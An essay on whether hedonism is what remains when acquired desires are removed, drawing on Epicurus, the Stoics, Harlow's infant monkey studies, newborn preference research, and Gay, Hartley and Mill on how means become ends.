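# Hedonism as what remains when acquired desires are removed

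## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Hedonism is a family of theories about pleasure and pain. The name comes from *hedone*, the Greek word for pleasure. *Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2013) traces the family to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and to Aristippus in Greece. Some hedonists make a claim about what people want, others about what is good for them. One line of thought connects the two claims. People want many things besides pleasure, but perhaps they learned to want those things because the things once brought pleasure. If every want learned in this way were removed, only the desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering would remain.

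Suppose a woman wants more money than she will ever spend. She also wants her friend to do well, and she wants to know the truth, including truths of no use to her. She wants sweet food, and she wants her toothache to end. On the face of it, only the last of these desires is about how she feels. If the hedonist is right, removing her acquired desires will remove her concern for her friend but leave her wish to be rid of the toothache, along with whatever part of her liking for sweets is really a desire for a pleasant taste.

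### Kinds of desire and kinds of hedonism

An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. The desire and the belief together produce a new desire, to go to the bar. The woman with the toothache likewise has an instrumental desire for a dentist's appointment.

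Such chains have to stop somewhere, or they would run in a circle or go on forever. They stop at intrinsic desires, which many philosophers call "ultimate": desires for something for its own sake. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, identifies them as desires that would persist even if the person stopped believing that satisfying them would help to satisfy any other desire. Garson adds that an instrumental desire can become intrinsic. For example, someone might befriend a neighbour to get invited to his dinner parties and come to care about him for his own sake.

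An acquired desire is an intrinsic desire that a person came to have through learning, either because its object was a means to something else or because pleasure accompanied it. A famous example is John Stuart Mill's miser, who first wants money for what it buys and later wants it for its own sake. An acquired desire is fully intrinsic and counts as acquired only because of its history, which may not be apparent from how the desire feels now.

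One form of hedonism, psychological hedonism, is the thesis that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. A psychological hedonist can accept that the woman wants her friend to do well. As Tilley (2012) explains in *Hedonism*, the view allows any desire that is subordinate to the desire for one's own pleasure, and people may deceive themselves about which of their desires are ultimate. This gives the psychological hedonist an answer to any counterexample. If a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, he can suppose that she expected a joyful afterlife, or half a second of pleasure in the sacrifice. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, being able to tell such a story is no reason to think it true. Heathwood thinks the counterexamples are clear, and that desires about what happens after one's own death are especially hard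 to explain away.

Genetic hedonism is the thesis that people desire many things for their own sake, but that each of these desires began in pleasure or the desire for it. Genetic hedonists can believe the soldier when she says she wanted her comrades to live, and not as a means to anything else. But they add that she would never have come to want this if helping others had not once felt good. On this definition, genetic hedonism is therefore incompatible with psychological hedonism, despite their similar names.

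Value hedonism is the thesis that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only suffering is bad in itself. It concerns what is good, regardless of what anyone wants, and it does not imply that people should aim at pleasure. Tilley and Heathwood point out that some people may get the most pleasure by forgetting about it and pursuing other things. So a value hedonist might have no objection to the woman continuing to care about the truth for its own sake.

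### The argument in three steps

The argument that leads from genetic hedonism to pleasure alone runs as follows:

1. People acquired every desire for something other than pleasure or relief from suffering because its object led to pleasure.
2. A person should drop any desire that she acquired in this way.
3. Nobody acquired the desire for pleasure in this way, so it stays.

The same goes for the aversion to suffering. The hedonic residue is the desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering, considered as all that remains after a test has removed the other desires. The pleasure is the woman's own. She learned to want her friend's happiness, so the test removes that desire along with her desire for money.

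Step 1 is a claim about how people acquire their desires, and psychologists can test it by studying infants and animals. A single unlearned desire for something other than pleasure would refute it. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found no evidence that all other impulses derive from pleasure by association. So far as he could observe, children want things other than pleasure just as adults do, if anything more so, because they act more on instinct and reflect less.

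Sweet food is a difficult case for the genetic hedonist, although it seems to support the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume held that hunger and thirst are desires for something other than pleasure. If an infant wants the food itself before it has had time to learn, then step 1 is false for one of the simplest desires.

Evolutionary theory also bears on step 1. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose 1998 argument Garson defends, considered two desires that natural selection might have given parents to make them look after their children. Parents might have an intrinsic desire for their children's welfare, or they might desire only their own pleasure and find childcare pleasant. Both designs rely on beliefs and desires, and neither should require more energy than the other. But a parent who cares only about pleasure will stop looking after the children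 if he or she stops believing that it is pleasant, so Sober and Wilson judged the direct desire more reliable and more likely to have evolved. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so deeply entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it. Garson answers that the pleasure-seeking design would still have more parts that could fail, and calls the argument strong though defeasible. Sober and Wilson were arguing against psychological hedonism, but their argument also poses a problem for genetic hedonism, because a parent who inherits a desire for a child's welfare does not have to learn it through pleasure.

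Evidence that pleasure and pain alter existing desires is much easier to find. Garson describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson gave a rat sugar water and induced nausea in it some hours later. The rat kept pursuing sugar water until it tasted some again, felt sick at once and quickly lost the goal. Drawing on Dickinson's work, Garson defends a theory he calls reinforcement hedonism, according to which people's ultimate desires, whatever they are for, last only because they are associated with pleasure. Even a monk's unsatisfied desire for sex can last a lifetime in this way, because he enjoys imagining its satisfaction. But this theory only explains why desires last. A desire could begin as an instinct and last only because of pleasure, in which case Garson would be right and step 1 would be wrong.

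No experiment could establish step 2, because it is a claim about what a person should do with a desire once she knows its history. Sidgwick thought that history was irrelevant. Even if everyone's earliest appetites were for pleasure alone, people now want other things, and he thought the earlier appetites could matter to ethics only if there were an original type of human appetite to which it is right to conform. He doubted that any hedonist would expressly maintain this. Tilley draws a related distinction between the object of a desire and whatever keeps the desire in existence, since a person can learn about one without learning anything about the other.

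A defender of step 2 does best to treat the acquisition as a kind of mistake. Perhaps the woman has confused money with what money brings. Heathwood reports a similar argument about judgments of value. If people get pleasure every time they appreciate great art, they may come to judge that appreciating art is good in itself, when it is only a very reliable means to something good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether there is any empirical evidence that the pleasure causes the judgment, or that nothing else does. It also suggests that the argument may work about as well in reverse. Pleasure generally helps to produce achievement and the like, so one could as easily explain away the belief that pleasure is the only good.

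Judgments, unlike desires, can be false, so it makes sense to ask how reliable their sources are. Neil Sinhababu asks this about moral beliefs in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He keeps the belief that pleasure is good because that belief comes from introspection, which he takes to be a reliable guide to what experience is like. The woman's love for her friend is neither true nor false, so anyone who wants her to drop it needs another account of what went wrong when she learned it.

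The desire for pleasure has a history too, which raises a problem for step 3, even though that step looks the safest. Hardly anyone supposes that people learn to dislike pain because the dislike is rewarded, but natural selection presumably favoured creatures that sought pleasure and avoided pain because those creatures survived and reproduced. If it counts against a desire that it exists only because of something else it led to, this counts against the desire for pleasure as much as the love of money, and there is no residue. The hedonist has to explain why learning through pleasure disqualifies a desire and selection for survival does not. Step 3 also assumes that "the desire for pleasure" refers to one thing with one origin, which is less obvious if an experience is a pleasure only because the person likes or wants it.

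Even if all three steps hold, value hedonism does not follow. Heathwood makes this point about an older argument from psychological hedonism. To get from what people desire to what is good for them, that argument needs the premise that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her, which amounts to a rival theory on which the satisfaction of desires is the fundamental good. The argument from the hedonic residue has the same problem. It needs a similar premise, on which pleasure would be good for the woman because it was the one thing she still desired.

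The three-step argument avoids another difficulty with the older argument. Sidgwick observed that if people always and inevitably pursue their own greatest pleasure, it makes no sense to say that they ought to, because a precept must be something people can deviate from. The woman does want money and truth, so telling her to stop is at least advice she could ignore.

### Removing a desire for its past or for its future

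Step 2 is an origin test, which removes a desire because of how a person acquired it. A hedonist could instead use a survival test, which removes a desire only if it would fade when the person vividly considered the relevant facts.

A desire can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the woman came to care about her friend because the friend made her laugh. The friend is now ill and no longer funny. The woman thinks all this through, including how the friendship began, and cares as much as before. Her concern fails the origin test and passes the survival test. Now suppose that she craves sweet food by instinct, and that the craving fades when she dwells on what sugar has done to her teeth. The craving passes the origin test and fails the survival test. Her wish for more money than she will ever spend could easily fail both.

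A hedonist who adopts the survival test must predict that every desire except the desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering would fade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of psychological egoism considers a similar prediction, that desires for things other than one's own welfare do not last long once they lose their connection to that welfare. Someone could in principle show this, but the evidence has not been forthcoming. Losing that connection is also a harsher test than thinking about the facts, so a desire might survive reflection on the facts but fade once the connection is gone. The choice of test matters for any scheme that relies on people's idealized wishes, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together.

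### How much of a desire is intrinsic

Most real desires are mixed. The woman may want money partly for what it does and partly for itself, and before anyone can apply either test to the intrinsic part, somebody has to separate it out. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a formula for doing so. His concern is how an AI could infer some of a person's values from others, and he uses "value" for roughly what other philosophers would call a desire. Let *o* be an outcome, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the other outcomes that, as the person sees it, *o* makes more or less likely. Then:

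V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

Here V(*o*) is the total value of *o* to the person, and r(*o*) is its intrinsic value. Each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes to expected value by way of one other outcome. In its simple version:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + V(not *x*)P(not *x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x* | not *o*) + V(not *x*)P(not *x* | not *o*)]

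P(*x* | *o*) is the probability that the person assigns to *x* if *o* happens. The full version counts only what *o* would cause, not what is merely correlated with it. Someone who is very susceptible to flu will value a vaccination highly. For someone already immune, the probability of flu is the same with or without the vaccination, so the two brackets cancel and the vaccination is worth almost nothing.

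de Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on where such chains end. A man exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. Ask him why he hates pain and he can give no reason: "This is an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object." The chain from exercise ends just where a hedonist would like it to. But Hume did not think that every chain ended there, and nothing in the formula requires r to be a measure of pleasure. de Font-Reaulx himself regards the idea that basic value consists of pleasure and pain as empirically implausible.

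Suppose that having the money, even unspent, lets the woman sleep soundly, and so raises her chance of a pleasant day from 0.5 to 0.7. A pleasant day is worth 10 to her and any other day is worth 0. The impact of the money is then 10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.5 = 2. If pleasant days are all that the money affects, it is worth 2 to her as a means. She values it at 3, so the remaining 1 is intrinsic value.

Suppose the money also wins her the respect of her neighbours, but the sum leaves this out. The value of that respect will then look like intrinsic value. Before calling the 1 an acquired desire, one has to rule out that it is an unlisted instrumental desire.

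Suppose the list is complete, and the woman discovers that she would sleep just as well without the money. Both probabilities become 0.7, the impact falls to 0, and the money is now worth only 1 to her. The survival test depends on whether that 1 would also fade once she had vividly taken in the facts. The origin test depends on where the 1 came from, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic because the sum is the same whether she was born wanting money or learned to want it over years of pleasant spending.

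## Newborns in Epicurus, the Stoics and Harlow's experiments

Newborns have hardly had time to learn anything, so looking at them is one way to find out whether a desire is learned. Philosophers have appealed to newborns this way since about 300 BCE, when Epicurus taught in Athens that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Psychologists' later experiments on newborn monkeys and human babies bear on the same question.

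### The cradle argument

Scholars call Epicurus's appeal to newborns the cradle argument. The fullest account of it is in Cicero's *About the Ends of Goods and Evils, Book I* (1914), a dialogue written in 45 BCE and translated by Harris Rackham. The Epicurean speaker, Torquatus, claims that every animal seeks pleasure and recoils from pain from birth, for as long as it remains "unperverted". Epicurus therefore saw no need to prove that pleasure is desirable. He thought people perceive this just as they perceive that fire is hot and honey sweet, so it is enough to point it out. Torquatus, however, sides with those followers who thought the school needed arguments, because so many philosophers deny that pleasure is a good.

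O'Keefe (2021), in *The Normativity of Nature in Epicurean Ethics and Politics*, argues against reading Epicurus's appeal to newborns as an early form of the three-step argument. On that reading, babies want pleasure, other people then teach them to want crowns and money, and adults should go back to wanting what babies want. But the Epicureans thought that corrupted adults also want pleasure and have false beliefs about how to get it, such as the belief that piling up wealth brings security. Nor could Epicurus say that nature intends people to live as babies do, because his school denied that nature intends anything. In Epicurean biology even the heart has no purpose. Animals that happened to have useful organs survived, and the others died out.

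On O'Keefe's reading, the argument starts from the claim that the good is whatever people pursue for its own sake. Adults are a poor source of evidence about what that is because they deceive themselves. The Epicurean poet Lucretius describes a man who hurries from his town house to his villa without realizing that his fear of death makes him restless. A baby has no theories about its own motives, so its behaviour is easier to interpret. But babies are not a model for adults, because they go for whatever pleasure is nearest, while a wise Epicurean gives up some pleasures to get greater ones later.

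O'Keefe reads Epicurus as a psychological hedonist, but acknowledges that John Cooper disputes this. On such a view, the woman who wants more money than she will ever spend may have no intrinsic desire for money. She wants to be secure and is mistaken about how to achieve that. Torquatus explains his ancestors' conduct similarly. Cicero had objected that the first Torquatus could hardly have been thinking of his own pleasure when he sentenced his son to death. His descendant answers that the sentence tightened discipline during a dangerous war, and so protected the citizens on whom the father's safety depended. This explanation is like the one about the soldier who expects a joyful afterlife, and it is no better supported.

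The argument therefore depends heavily on what babies want. O'Keefe points out that the twentieth-century philosopher Ralph Barton Perry also identified the good with what people like and seek for its own sake. Perry was not a hedonist, because he thought people seek many things besides pleasure.

### Necessary, unnecessary and empty desires

Epicurus thought people should get rid of some desires, and he sorted desires into three classes. A thirsty person's desire to drink is natural and necessary. The desire for expensive food is natural but unnecessary. The desire for a crown, or for a statue of oneself, is neither natural nor necessary, and Epicurus called such desires empty. A desire is necessary if a person must satisfy it to be happy, to be free from bodily trouble or to stay alive. The surviving texts give examples of natural desires but no similar criterion for them. O'Keefe concludes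 that natural desires are inborn and do not depend on reasoning.

Desires for the same thing can belong to different classes. O'Keefe takes an example from the philosopher Julia Annas. If a hungry man sees a lobster and wants it, but would settle for bread, his desire is unnecessary but harmless. If he comes to believe that he needs lobster, and is upset when there is none, his desire is empty.

This looks like an origin test, since people have to learn their empty desires, but Epicurus did not approve of a desire just because it was inborn. According to a surviving saying from his school, unnecessary natural desires should be satisfied only if they do no harm. The origin of a desire mattered mainly because it determined how to treat it. An empty desire rests on a false belief, so a good argument can get rid of it. Sexual desire does not rest on a belief in the same way, and even a wise person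 can only manage it. Epicurus was closer to the survival test here, because he expected the desire for a statue to fade once a person saw that the statue would not make life more pleasant.

Friendship does not appear in the classification. The Epicureans said that it arises from its usefulness, and O'Keefe suggests that they thought people reason their way into it, as with courage. According to Torquatus, however, some Epicureans held that people first seek one another's company for pleasure, and that familiarity then leads them to love their friends for their own sake, even when the friendship brings no advantage. This is genetic hedonism about friendship. Those Epicureans used it to defend friendship and did not take it as a reason to give up that love.

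Epicurus held that there is no neutral state between pleasure and pain, so someone free of all pain is in a state of pleasure, and in fact the highest pleasure, which can then vary but not increase. Cicero has Torquatus defend this view with a story about a statue in Athens of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who holds out one hand in allusion to a favourite argument. The argument is that the hand, as it is, wants nothing, but would want pleasure if pleasure were a good, so pleasure is not a good. Torquatus thinks this works against the Cyrenaics, the followers of Aristippus, who took pleasure to be an agreeable sensation. He thinks it fails against Epicurus, because a hand that does not hurt already has the pleasure it would want.

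Babies seem to want more than freedom from pain. *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus* (Ward, 2024) describes Cicero's objection that the Epicureans watch newborns pursue active pleasures, such as quenching a thirst, but conclude that adults should aim at the state of not being thirsty. Ward warns that Cicero is not always fair to his rivals, but the objection seems reasonable. O'Keefe quotes a version of the cradle argument from the sceptic Sextus Empiricus in which the newborn cries when the cold air strikes it, which is evidence of an aversion to pain. Showing that babies also want positive pleasure would take a different observation, perhaps of a baby that goes on sucking when it is full. The difference matters for the hedonic residue because a person who wanted only to be free of pain could be completely satisfied, unlike someone who wanted more and more delight.

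### The Stoic reply

The Stoics thought Epicurus was wrong about what newborns want. In Book III of the same dialogue, Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931), Cato argues for them that a newborn animal is attached to itself and wants whatever preserves it. His evidence is that infants seek what is good for their health, and reject the opposite, before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. He treats any pleasure they then get from what they seek as a side effect. Cato adds that everyone would rather have a sound body than a deformed one, even if the deformed one were equally useful. He also observes that children enjoy working things out for themselves when they gain nothing by it, though an Epicurean could reply that this enjoyment is itself a pleasure.

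Cato denies that pleasure is among the first things an animal wants, partly because he fears that many immoral consequences would follow if it were. That fear may be a reason to hope that the Stoics are right, but it is not evidence about what babies want.

Watching babies seems unlikely to settle the dispute. When a hungry newborn turns to the breast, the Epicurean says that it wants pleasure or relief, and the Stoic says that it wants what will keep it alive. Offering a sweet liquid with no nourishment may not separate the two accounts. A baby that drinks it seems to want pleasure, but the Stoic can reply that sweet things are usually nourishing, so an animal built to preserve itself would naturally have an impulse towards them. Cato's claim about timing is just as hard to test, because a baby that moves towards the breast before tasting milk has already been cold and perhaps hungry, and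 the movement alone does not show whether a feeling prompted it.

If babies pursue something that nothing in their experience has connected with pleasure, then they did not learn to want it through pleasure. They might still want it only for the pleasure of having it, but their behaviour can count against step 1 of the three-step argument, which is a claim about learning.

Even if we knew what babies want, that would not explain why adults should be guided by it. Cato himself thinks that later desires can outrank earlier ones. People often come to value a new friend more than the person who introduced them, and they may likewise come to value wisdom more than the instincts that led them to it. If Cato is right, step 2 is a mistake, because a person's best desire may be one she acquired late.

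Ward explains Cicero's complaint that the Stoics begin with an infant who cares about its whole self, body included, and end with an adult for whom only virtue counts as good. Ward finds in Cicero's criticisms two requirements for any appeal to nature. The goal it recommends must suit adults, and that goal must be plausibly connected to the starting point. A proposal that adults should want only what they wanted as infants easily meets the second requirement but has trouble meeting the first. O'Keefe's Epicurus avoids this problem because he never tells adults to imitate babies. Anyone who wants to remove adult desires because babies lack them still has to explain what is wrong with learning new desires.

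### Monkeys with two mothers

By the 1950s many psychologists held a view much like step 1. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes them as holding that the basic motives were hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex, and that all others, including love, derived from these. On this view, a baby learns to love its mother by association, because she is there whenever its hunger and thirst go away. Mill used the same process to explain his miser.

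Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, came to doubt this theory while raising newborn rhesus monkeys on bottles. He noticed that they clung to the gauze diapers on the floors of their cages and threw tantrums when someone took the diapers away to change them. So he built two kinds of artificial mother, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in soft terry cloth, and gave each of eight newborn monkeys access to both. Four got milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother. If love comes from feeding, the second four should have become attached to the wire mother.

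Milk intake and growth did not differ between the infants fed by the wire mother and those fed by the cloth mother, but both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow reports that the wire-fed infants spent no more time on the wire mother than feeding required. In footage from 1960, which Comer presents in *"Wire Mothers" and Attachment*, Harlow says that one of them, baby 106, spent 17 or 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and less than one on the wire mother. The wire-fed infants also became less responsive to the wire mother as they grew older, whereas the feeding theory predicts that months of milk should have made them more responsive.

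The cloth mother also calmed the infants. When Harlow frightened them with a moving toy bear, they ran to her regardless of which mother had fed them. He also put some of them in a strange room six feet square. When the cloth mother was there, they used her as a base for exploring, and their signs of distress fell by half. The wire mother was no help, even to monkeys that had never known any other.

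Harlow and Zimmerman (1959), in *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, thought feeding probably made affection appear sooner and start out stronger, although it was neither necessary nor sufficient for affection. Motion and warmth mattered as well as softness. Harlow's monkeys preferred a rocking mother to a stationary one, and *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes an infant that became less affectionate and explored less after researchers replaced the warm surrogate it had been raised with by a cold one. Eight monkeys is a small sample, but the preference for cloth was very large and appeared in every test Harlow tried.

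The infants apparently had an unlearned liking for soft contact, and through it they learned to love the cloth mother in particular. Harlow kept four other monkeys without any surrogate for 250 days. When he then put both mothers in their cages, the monkeys screamed and kept as far away as they could. Their fear eased after 12 to 48 hours, and within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one.

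The infants that grew up with the cloth mother had come to want more than softness. In the strange room without her, clutching a cloth diaper did not calm them. After separating them from her, Harlow sometimes placed her in the room under a clear plastic box. Once the infants got used to the box, they were far calmer than when she was absent, although they could not touch her. They showed little or no loss of interest in her after 18 months of separation. Harlow contrasted this with responses that animals learn through pairing with food, which die out fairly quickly once the food stops.

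Harlow had good evidence that infant monkeys do not learn to love their mothers from being fed, but they may still learn it from pleasure. His results fit that theory fairly well.

### Curiosity in infant monkeys

Curiosity is harder for the genetic hedonist to explain. In 1950 Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart a mechanical puzzle even though they got nothing for solving it. When the experimenters later added food, the monkeys tended to do worse. But these monkeys were not newborns, and they might have already learned that handling things leads to food.

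Infants are better evidence. Harlow's colleague Robert Butler had found that monkeys in a dimly lit box would open a window for hours just to look out, and far more often to see another monkey than a bowl of fruit. Harlow tried a similar test on newborns. *Love in Infant Monkeys* describes three-day-olds, barely able to walk, that crawled across the box to reach the lever that opened the window. Some pressed it hundreds of times within a few hours, though they had never received food as a reward for looking out. Harlow concluded that this curiosity is innate, much as Cato might have expected from his remark about children.

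### What human newborns prefer

Human newborns cannot move toward what they prefer, so researchers measure where they look and which way they turn their heads. According to *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), babies prefer to look at face-like patterns within minutes of birth, as do newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* (2023) notes that it is unclear whether babies prefer faces as such or a simpler visual feature that faces have. Either way, they can hardly have learned the preference from being fed.

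Experiments on smell come closest to repeating Harlow's comparison in humans, because they compare a smell that babies know from feeding with one that they don't. Roberts, Damon and colleagues (2025), in *Breastfeeding, bonding, and olfaction*, report that babies who have had only formula since birth turn more towards the breast odour of an unfamiliar breastfeeding woman than towards the smell of their own formula. Similarly, in *The Secretion of Areolar (Montgomery's) Glands from Lactating Women Elicits Selective, Unconditional Responses in Neonates* (2009), three-day-olds responded more strongly to the odour of glands around the nipple than to their usual milk, which they had smelled repeatedly while sucking and getting full. If babies learned all their preferences from feeding, they should have responded more strongly to the milk.

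Roberts and colleagues do not rule out that babies learn breast odour in the womb, since amniotic fluid is chemically similar to it. Learning after birth can also be very fast. *Early development of olfactory circuit function* (2023) reports that rat pups come to prefer an arbitrary smell after ten minutes' exposure to it together with warmth, touch or milk. Some human preferences clearly depend on experience. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026) reports that breastfed two-week-olds prefer their own mother's odour to another woman's, while bottle-fed babies do not. The cradle argument needs an untaught baby, and a three-day-old is not one, although it has had no chance to learn some of its apparent preferences.

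A recent experiment suggests that newborns prefer to watch helpful behaviour. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-olds two animations side by side. In one, a ball tried and failed to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. The babies looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. When the first ball was inert, so that the second was only pushing an object, newborns showed no significant preference. A preregistered replication of the helping and hindering condition found much the same result, with 14 of 18 babies again looking longer at the helping.

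However, a baby may look at something without wanting it, let alone wanting others to get help. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether the newborns were responding to anything moral or only to one ball moving in line with what another was doing. Related findings in older infants are also in doubt, because ManyBabies, a collaboration between many laboratories, did not find a preference for helpers among them. Kiley Hamlin, who co-wrote the newborn study, discusses that failure and her own recent trouble replicating classic results in *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate. A genetic hedonist has more reason to worry about the findings on smell and curiosity.

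### Whether contact and curiosity are just more pleasures

A hedonist can accept nearly all of these findings. Soft contact feels good, so naturally the monkeys wanted it, and Harlow himself called it "contact comfort". In *Preference for various surrogate surfaces among infant rhesus monkeys*, Furchner and Harlow tested two infants with four surrogates. The infants spent the most time on the one covered in cotton sock and the least on the one covered in sandpaper, as expected if they were seeking a pleasant feeling. Touch can teach a rat pup to like a smell, just as milk can. Looking out of a window and taking a puzzle apart may be fun. Perhaps, then, the psychologists of the 1950s had roughly the right theory but counted too few things as pleasures.

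This reply works well for the cloth mother but is less convincing for a baby that turns towards a face in the first minutes of its life. Pleasure cannot have taught the baby to make that first turn, because the baby had not yet had the pleasure of seeing a face. The hedonist might answer that the first turn is only a reflex, and that a desire develops once the baby has enjoyed the result. That could be true, but if every unlearned movement counts as a reflex until some pleasure has followed it, no observation of a newborn could count against step 1. Such observations could not support hedonism either, since a newborn's crying in the cold air may also be a reflex.

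A monkey may want to look out of the window because looking is pleasant, or it may find looking pleasant because it wants to see what is there. In the second case, the pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure, so it cannot be the source of that desire. We cannot tell from lever presses which explanation is right, because that depends on what makes an experience pleasant.

The experiments do rule out the simplest form of genetic hedonism, in which an infant starts with only hunger, thirst and an aversion to pain, and acquires everything else by association with their relief. If the woman with the toothache is anything like Harlow's monkeys, she would still want to be held and to see what is outside the window after someone removed all her acquired desires, whether for the pleasure of it or for its own sake. She would lose her love for her friend, because she had to learn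 it. The monkeys also had to learn to love the cloth mother, and they were still glad to have her in the room when they could no longer touch her.

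## The miser in Mill's account of acquired desires

Nobody is born wanting money. An infant monkey may have an unlearned liking for soft cloth, but anyone who wants coins for their own sake must have acquired that desire. Philosophers have used the miser as an example of an acquired desire since the eighteenth century, and the best-known discussion is John Stuart Mill's. Mill agreed with the genetic hedonists about how the miser got his desire, but he did not think its origin was a reason to get rid of it.

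### How a means becomes an end

The history of this account starts with John Gay, a country pastor. According to Schneewind (2012), in *John Gay*, people remember him for one essay, published in 1731 as the preface to a translation of a Latin treatise on evil. In it, Gay argued against Francis Hutcheson, who thought that people have an inborn moral sense. Hutcheson observed that people approve of kindness immediately, without working out whether it will benefit them, and even when it leaves them worse off. Gay agreed but denied that this approval must be inborn. Misers love money just as immediately, and he wondered why nobody had proposed a "pecuniary sense" to explain them.

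On Gay's account, a man first notices that money gets him things he enjoys. He looks forward to those things, so the thought of having money becomes pleasant, and he begins to want it. Getting it gives him actual pleasure, and then he wants to keep it. Eventually he stops thinking about what the money is for. The ideas of money and pleasure now occur to him together, even if his money no longer buys him anything. Gay compared this to the way people reason. Nobody traces every belief back to an axiom, because it would take too long, so people stop at something they remember having settled. When they act, they stop at what Gay called "resting places", and in time they forget that they first wanted these only as means to something else.

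Gay thought the love of knowledge, fame and even gardening could arise in the same way. He also thought people copy many of these associations from others, as when a son adopts his father's political party. This is a slight problem for step 1 of the three-step argument, because the son may never have got any pleasure from the party. The hedonist can answer that the son wanted his father's approval and supported the party to get it.

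David Hartley, a physician who credited Gay with the idea, developed it in *Observations on Man* (1749). In his example, a child sees that money buys pleasant things, that other people value it, that they give special attention to anyone who has it, and that fine clothes and grand houses go with it. Each of these makes the coin more appealing, until the child prefers it to many immediate pleasures. In describing how a scholar comes to love a science, Hartley adds that the contributing pleasures fuse into one and the scholar can no longer tell them apart. The woman who wants to know useless truths might therefore find no sign of how her desire began, however carefully she examined it. Hartley thought one could still infer the origin from outside evidence, such as people's tendency to become fond of a subject after it has brought them some large advantage.

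Money keeps buying pleasant things throughout life, so Hartley had to explain why everyone does not become a miser. He answered that other associations counteract the love of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* compares these "counter-associations" to the forces of repulsion in the chemistry of his day. A young man who badly wants something has to spend money to get it, which gradually weakens his reluctance to spend. People also notice that riches do not prevent illness or death, and some are too busy pursuing fame or learning to care about money. In old age, many of the things a person used to buy become dull or unobtainable, so the love of money meets less resistance. Hartley also observed that most people feel differently about the same sum in gold, in silver and in notes, which would be odd if they wanted money only for what it buys.

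Hartley's account did not lead him to recommend the hedonic residue. He wrote that "the sensual and selfish appetites are the original of all the rest", but he considered them sinful and wanted people to restrain and eventually eradicate them. He wanted to keep the love of God and of one's neighbour, which grows out of those appetites. This is roughly the opposite of the origin test, which leaves the original appetites and removes the desires acquired from them.

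Hartley also denied that every intelligent being has an abstract desire for happiness throughout its life. He thought that people first enjoy particular things, and that this experience leads them to seek more enjoyment. If he was right, the general desire for pleasure is itself learned, and step 3 of the argument is false. The origin test would then leave only whatever a newborn feels about particular tastes and pains.

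### Mill's parts of happiness

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He concluded that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is desirable because people desire it. To show that nothing else is desirable, he also needed it to be true that people desire nothing else. But he admitted that they seem to desire other things, such as virtue, and he thought the desire for virtue was as authentic a fact as the desire for happiness. He tried to resolve this difficulty with the psychology of association that his father, James Mill, had set out.

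Mill says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth lies entirely in what it will buy. Yet the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires that money once served fade. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the r of money has gone from zero to a positive value. Mill concludes that the miser now wants money as a part of his happiness and no longer as a means to it.

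Mill says the same of power and fame, except that each, unlike money, gives some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural. But he thinks that people are drawn to them mainly because they are so useful for getting other things, and that association then turns this attraction into a direct desire, which in some people becomes stronger than any other.

Virtue is the case Mill cares about most. He thinks people at first want it only because it tends to bring pleasure and especially to protect them from pain. A child might tell the truth at first only to avoid a scolding. Later she hates lying, even when nobody could catch her, and Mill would say honesty has become part of her happiness.

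Mill judges acquired desires by their effects, regardless of their origin or whether they would fade on reflection. He approves of the love of money, power and fame until they do more harm than good to the general happiness. He wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as they can, because nothing else makes a person such a blessing to others. He would want the woman to lose her love of money if it led her to cheat her tenants, but she may keep it if she only hoards. He would encourage her concern for her friend, though it too was once a means to something else.

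Mill also has a hedonistic reason to keep acquired desires. Without them, he says, life would be "very ill provided with sources of happiness". He thinks the pleasures they bring last longer than the primitive ones, fill more of a person's life and can even be more intense. If he is right, a value hedonist should reject step 2 of the argument, because someone who dropped all her acquired desires would lose most of the pleasure available to her.

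It is less clear that Mill is still a hedonist after saying this. G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), called the talk of parts of happiness "contemptible nonsense". He argued that if happiness is pleasure, the miser's coins cannot be part of it, because they are not in his mind. He added that hedonism depends on a sharp distinction between means and ends, which Mill destroys by treating something that is only a means as part of the end.

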